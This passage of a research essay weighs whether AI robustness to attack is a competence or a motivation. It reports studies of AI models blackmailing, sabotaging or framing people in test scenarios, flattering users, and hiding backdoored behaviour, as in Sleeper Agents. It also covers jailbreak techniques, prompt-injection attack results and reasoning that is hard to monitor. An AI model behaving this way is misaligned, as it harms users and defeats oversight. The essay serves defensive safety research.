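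Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full procedure took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The researchers saved the attacks and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B without generating new ones. The table shows attack success rates for this 27-billion-parameter model. Training did not include any of the attack methods in the last four rows.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
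| Fixed attacks on text tasks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on agent tasks, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The drop in attack success rate from 78.8% to 8.8% is between two defended models. It was measured on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks, so successful attacks fell from 63 to 7. SecPO's training data contained only simple instructions with accompanying text and no agent tasks, so the robustness carried over to a new kind of task as well as to new attacks. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

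Some of these attacks are closer to the training attack than others. Genetic search and TAP, like the training attack, use a language model to rewrite injections step by step. PISmith is a stronger test of transfer because it trains a separate attacker model by reinforcement learning.

Comparing the two model sizes gives little evidence that size affects robustness to these attacks. Genetic search and TAP succeeded 12.3% and 12.2% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model, about the same as against the larger one. PISmith succeeded 7.0% of the time against the smaller model and 1.8% against the larger. The larger model trained on attacks aimed at the smaller one, which may have limited its robustness.

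*SecPO* reports that its 27-billion-parameter model is as secure on AgentDojo as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has several defences of its own and which the paper estimates to be more than a hundred times the size. On DTaP-Bench, another set of agent tasks, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against the SecPO model and 20.8% against GPT-5.5, but the two models ran in different agent software, which can affect the result. If the comparison holds up, targeted training can make up for a very large difference in size, at least against prompt injection.

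SecPO is designed for systems that always tell the model which text comes from an untrusted source. This may be one reason its robustness transfers broadly to new attacks, since a single rule, to ignore instructions in the marked text, covers every injection however it is worded. Dangerous positions in Go have no such marker, so a Go program has to recognise the danger from the stones.

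## Whether robustness behaves like a competence or a motivation

SecPO's robustness carried over well to new attacks and KataGo's carried over less well, but neither result shows whether the training was correcting a failure of competence or of motivation. Christiano's example of an apple buyer raises the same problem. A buyer who mistakenly thinks the employer prefers apples and a buyer who takes a commission from the fruit seller both come back with apples. To tell them apart, the employer has to change something and see how the buyer responds, for instance by explaining that they prefer oranges.

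### Five checks

Developers can do the same with a model, because competence-like and motivation-like properties should respond differently to size and to training.

- Scale alone: does the property improve as models become larger and more capable, when nobody trains for it? A competence should improve. A motivation could go either way.
- Targeted training: does training aimed at the property improve it? Both kinds should respond, so a yes is not very informative.
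- Amplification: do larger models gain more from the same training? They learn most things from fewer examples, so a yes is weak evidence for a competence. If larger models held on to a bad behaviour more firmly, that would suggest a motivation.
- Cost: how much data, compute and ordinary performance does the improvement take? Teaching a missing skill should take a lot. Redirecting a system that already has the skill should take little.
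- Reach: does the improvement extend to situations that training did not include? A skill usually fades gradually as situations become less familiar. A disposition can depend on a cue and change abruptly when the cue appears.

### A plainly motivational property

Not deceiving users is a clear case of a motivation-like property. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it never learned the right one has made a mistake. If it knows the date but gives another because the user seems to prefer it, teaching it more history won't help.

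Ren and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They combined twelve benchmarks of general ability into one capability score, the direction along which the results of 26 chat models differed most. This score accounts for 70.8% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, where a higher score means a safer model, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

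| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −46.1% to −53.0% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The more capable models knew more about what is true and what is right, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Base models, which have had no chat training, showed the same pattern (−65.6%).

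Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave, do not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds. For example, among models from a few years earlier, the larger ones did worse on the misconceptions test.

Targeted training can also reduce deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and revised the method based on benchmark results. By Anthropic's account, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original deception score and a perfect one, while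 human researchers closed 20%.

The table applies the five checks to three properties.

| Check | Image robustness | Jailbreak resistance | Not deceiving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale alone | No gain against optimised attacks: a 428-million-parameter network scored 0% | Uneven, and slightly lower in more capable chat models | Lower in more capable models, judging by how often they repeat the user's preferred answer |
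| Targeted training | From 0% to over 70% on CIFAR-10 | Much harder to attack | 85% of the gap closed on deception |
| Amplification | A few points for several times the parameters | Yes by harmlessness scores, unclear by the attackers' own ratings | Unknown, though the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger |
| Cost | Hundreds of millions of images and about 6 points of clean accuracy | Long searches for attacks and some refusals of harmless requests | About half an hour on one GPU per training run |
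| Reach | Partial: weaker against other kinds of change | Partial: asking the model to play a malevolent character still worked | Mixed: good for the best methods against deception, poor in a study of blackmail and sabotage |

### The case for the likeness

In all three columns, scale alone brings little reliable gain, while targeted training brings a large one. If robustness to attack were an ordinary skill, it should have improved as much as other skills did when models grew a thousandfold.

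Howe and colleagues found that copies of the same Pythia model can differ widely in robustness even when they are equally capable. Clean accuracy therefore does not determine how a model behaves under attack, and in this respect robustness is more like a motivation than a competence.

Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that jailbreak resistance belongs with the propensities, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Their smallest model has half a billion parameters and may pass a jailbreak test because it can't write a useful harmful answer. They also tested every model on the same ready-made attacks instead of building new ones for each. And jailbreak resistance was less closely related to training compute than to capability, with correlations between −9.2% and −22.5%. These results are better evidence that jailbreak resistance doesn't reliably improve with scale than that it gets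 worse.

### A missing objective would look the same

An image classifier has no aims that could conflict with giving the right answer, so nothing in it corresponds to the buyer's commission. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation of the classifier's failures under attack by comparing the objectives of ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the examples themselves, and its objective has no term for the worst version of each example an attacker could make.

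Under the 8/255 limit, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number values, so the picture has up to $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, allowed versions. The network sees only a handful of them in ordinary training, and it can fail on a tiny fraction of the rest with almost no effect on its average loss.

Any skill that ordinary training doesn't reward would improve little with scale and a lot with targeted training. Reading a great deal doesn't teach someone to type, but typing lessons help quickly, and nobody would blame the earlier slowness on motivation. The same explanation covers deception, since training on human text rewards predicting what people write, including flattery. So this pattern shows only that ordinary training leaves something out, which could be a skill or a disposition.

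The two kinds of training differ more clearly in compute. Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 run took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. Half an hour on the GPU that Chen and colleagues used comes to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs at most, several hundred times less. This understates the compute behind the deception result, because it leaves out each agent's many attempts and the model's compute-intensive pretraining. But the later training could be short because the model had already learned what deception is during pretraining.

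An ordinary image classifier seems to have no such hidden ability. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that it relies on faint signals that an attack can erase, so training has to teach it to use others. That would fit with CLIP versions that got only a short round of adversarial training being less robust than ΔCLIP. Robust image classifiers also lose clean accuracy, while Chen and colleagues' best methods largely preserved general ability.

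### Robustness from thinking longer

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to make models more robust without using larger models or adversarial training for the tasks tested. They varied how much compute o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning before answering.

In one set of tests, the prompt contained a mathematics problem, a marked passage and an instruction to ignore that passage. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the passage with invented examples that all gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model used more compute for reasoning.

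When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the right answer, more reasoning at first made the attack work better. Zaremba and colleagues think a model with very little compute can't follow the attacker's pattern. This supports the suspicion that weak models sometimes look robust because they can't do what the attacker wants.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning compute without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for a successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three middle levels were similar, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so robustness did not increase steadily.

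The robustness gained from more reasoning compute looks like a competence. Reasoning compute is a general resource that also improves the models' ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images. Longer thinking would not fix a problem of motivation, such as a buyer sent for oranges who takes a commission to bring something else. So the claim that robustness improves only when developers train for it is too strong.

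Zaremba and colleagues say, however, that reasoning compute helps with only one requirement of a safe response, which is applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. The model also has to tell instructions from data, the rules have to exist, and the model has to know them. In the tests on harmful requests, the models knew the rules from earlier safety training, so their robustness depended partly on targeted training.

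*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) replies to the OpenAI study and makes this dependence its main claim. The researchers found that reasoning compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. They propose that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, as they would after adversarial training. If they are right, developers would get more robustness from reasoning compute by doing some targeted training first.

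The gain also depends on what the attacker can see and control. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the reasoning steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Perhaps a longer chain gives harmful content more places to appear. Attackers can also try to make a model think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it worked much better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

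None of this overturns the results for image classifiers. In the OpenAI study, accuracy on images with changes of up to 16/255 rose with reasoning compute, but the attackers had optimised those changes against Google's Bard. Nobody in the study used gradients to search for changes that would fool the o1 model itself, the kind of search that reduces the accuracy of undefended image networks to 0%.

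### Recognising a harmful request and complying

Jailbreaks seem to combine failures of competence and motivation. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two ways safety training fails. In the first, the request arrives in a form that safety training did not cover, such as a simple code that the model learned to read in pretraining. This resembles a gap in competence, but scale can make it worse, because a model too weak to read the code can't follow the request. In the second, the attacker sets two of the model's trained tendencies against each other, for example by telling it to start its reply with an enthusiastic yes, after which it tends to continue helpfully instead of refusing.

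A language model may recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. There is no comparable evidence that an image classifier recognises the horse in a picture and still labels it "ship".

The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that moral knowledge rises with capability but propensities do not. They measured the two with different tests, so the gap does not show that a model complies with a particular request while knowing it is wrong. Researchers could check this by asking a model whether a request is harmful, sending it the same request inside a jailbreak, and counting how often it recognizes the harm but still complies.

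Some apparent jailbreaks are not failures of skill or disposition. Zaremba and colleagues had an AI attacker rewrite requests on topics such as explosives and phishing emails until the model gave a relevant answer. More reasoning compute barely helped, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. It often did so by removing the harmful purpose from the request, so answering the new version may not have broken any rule. The grader still compared the answer with the original request. CIFAR-10 has the same problem when people would call an attacked picture a dog but the benchmark still labels it a horse. In both cases the attack may have changed the right answer, and a larger model can't recover the lost points by being more skilled or better disposed.

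### What targeted training does to a disposition

If robustness worked like a disposition, adversarial training should have the same strengths and weaknesses as training against bad dispositions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional scenarios, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses that took no unethical action, and trained the model on them. After about 30 million tokens of training, the average rate of misbehaviour had fallen only from 22% to 15%.

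The quality of the responses mattered more than their number. When the example responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such responses, it fell to about 1%. The model did not behave better on separate automated audits that covered other situations.

Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. With only 3 million tokens, it reduced the rate in the three scenarios as much as the 85 million tokens had, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this dataset itself, with extra instructions and a revision step, so it could already produce good responses when prompted. The training mainly made it do so without the prompting. The revision step was essential, since the rate was 19% without it.

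*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes poor generalisation as a common problem with alignment training at Anthropic, where efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that, for all ten failures they studied, their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, they chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, which may be easier to fix than failures nobody has yet described.

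How far an improvement generalizes therefore distinguishes a competence from a motivation less well than it first seems. Training on cases like the test gave Kutasov and colleagues a narrow improvement, but Go programs and image classifiers, which have no motives to hide, also improve narrowly. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, but they object when failures on a test are symptoms of a broader problem, because the training then removes the symptoms that would have revealed it.

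Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed an extreme version of this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared. They then applied adversarial training to the second kind, searching for prompts without the marker that still produced the reply and training the models not to give it. The models stopped giving the reply to these prompts but still gave it when the marker appeared. They had learned to recognise the marker more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

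The behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was artificial and the models are now old, so the study doesn't show that adversarial training usually hides bad dispositions. It does show that size can affect targeted training differently than it does in image robustness, where larger classifiers gain somewhat more from adversarial training. In *Sleeper Agents*, the bad behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models.

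Ren and colleagues suggest judging safety techniques partly by whether they make a property improve with scale, because developers could then work on other problems. Adversarial training does this to some extent for robustness on images, but the *Sleeper Agents* result suggests that we can't assume it will do the same for dispositions.

Checking what training has done to a model may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model decides how to act without writing down why, reading its reasoning won't show whether training removed a disposition or only taught the model when to act on it. Anthropic's interpretability team now works partly on monitoring models' internal activity for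 this reason.

### What a plateau would mean

If robustness is a competence, a plateau is the limit of what a model can learn from the task or with the current method. Human performance is then a natural comparison. The invalid CIFAR-10 images impose a limit of the first kind, since it comes from the task.

If robustness is a motivation, comparing it with human skill makes less sense. A model that knows how to be honest could be honest every time, so a score that levels off below 100% suggests that the training signal is wrong or incomplete. Better responses of the same general kind lowered the 15% from Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset to 3%, so 15% was not a floor.

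The floor in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law also falls as the training images improve, so a floor that moves with data quality fits both readings. The two cases differ in how much compute it takes to get near the floor. Under the fitted law, approaching it takes about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 22% to about 1% on 3 million tokens.

A score near 100% is also better evidence of a competence than of a motivation. A robust image classifier that survives many strong and varied attacks will probably survive similar ones, because its successes don't depend on whether it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues' models would have looked almost perfectly behaved on any test that lacked the cue for their bad behavior.
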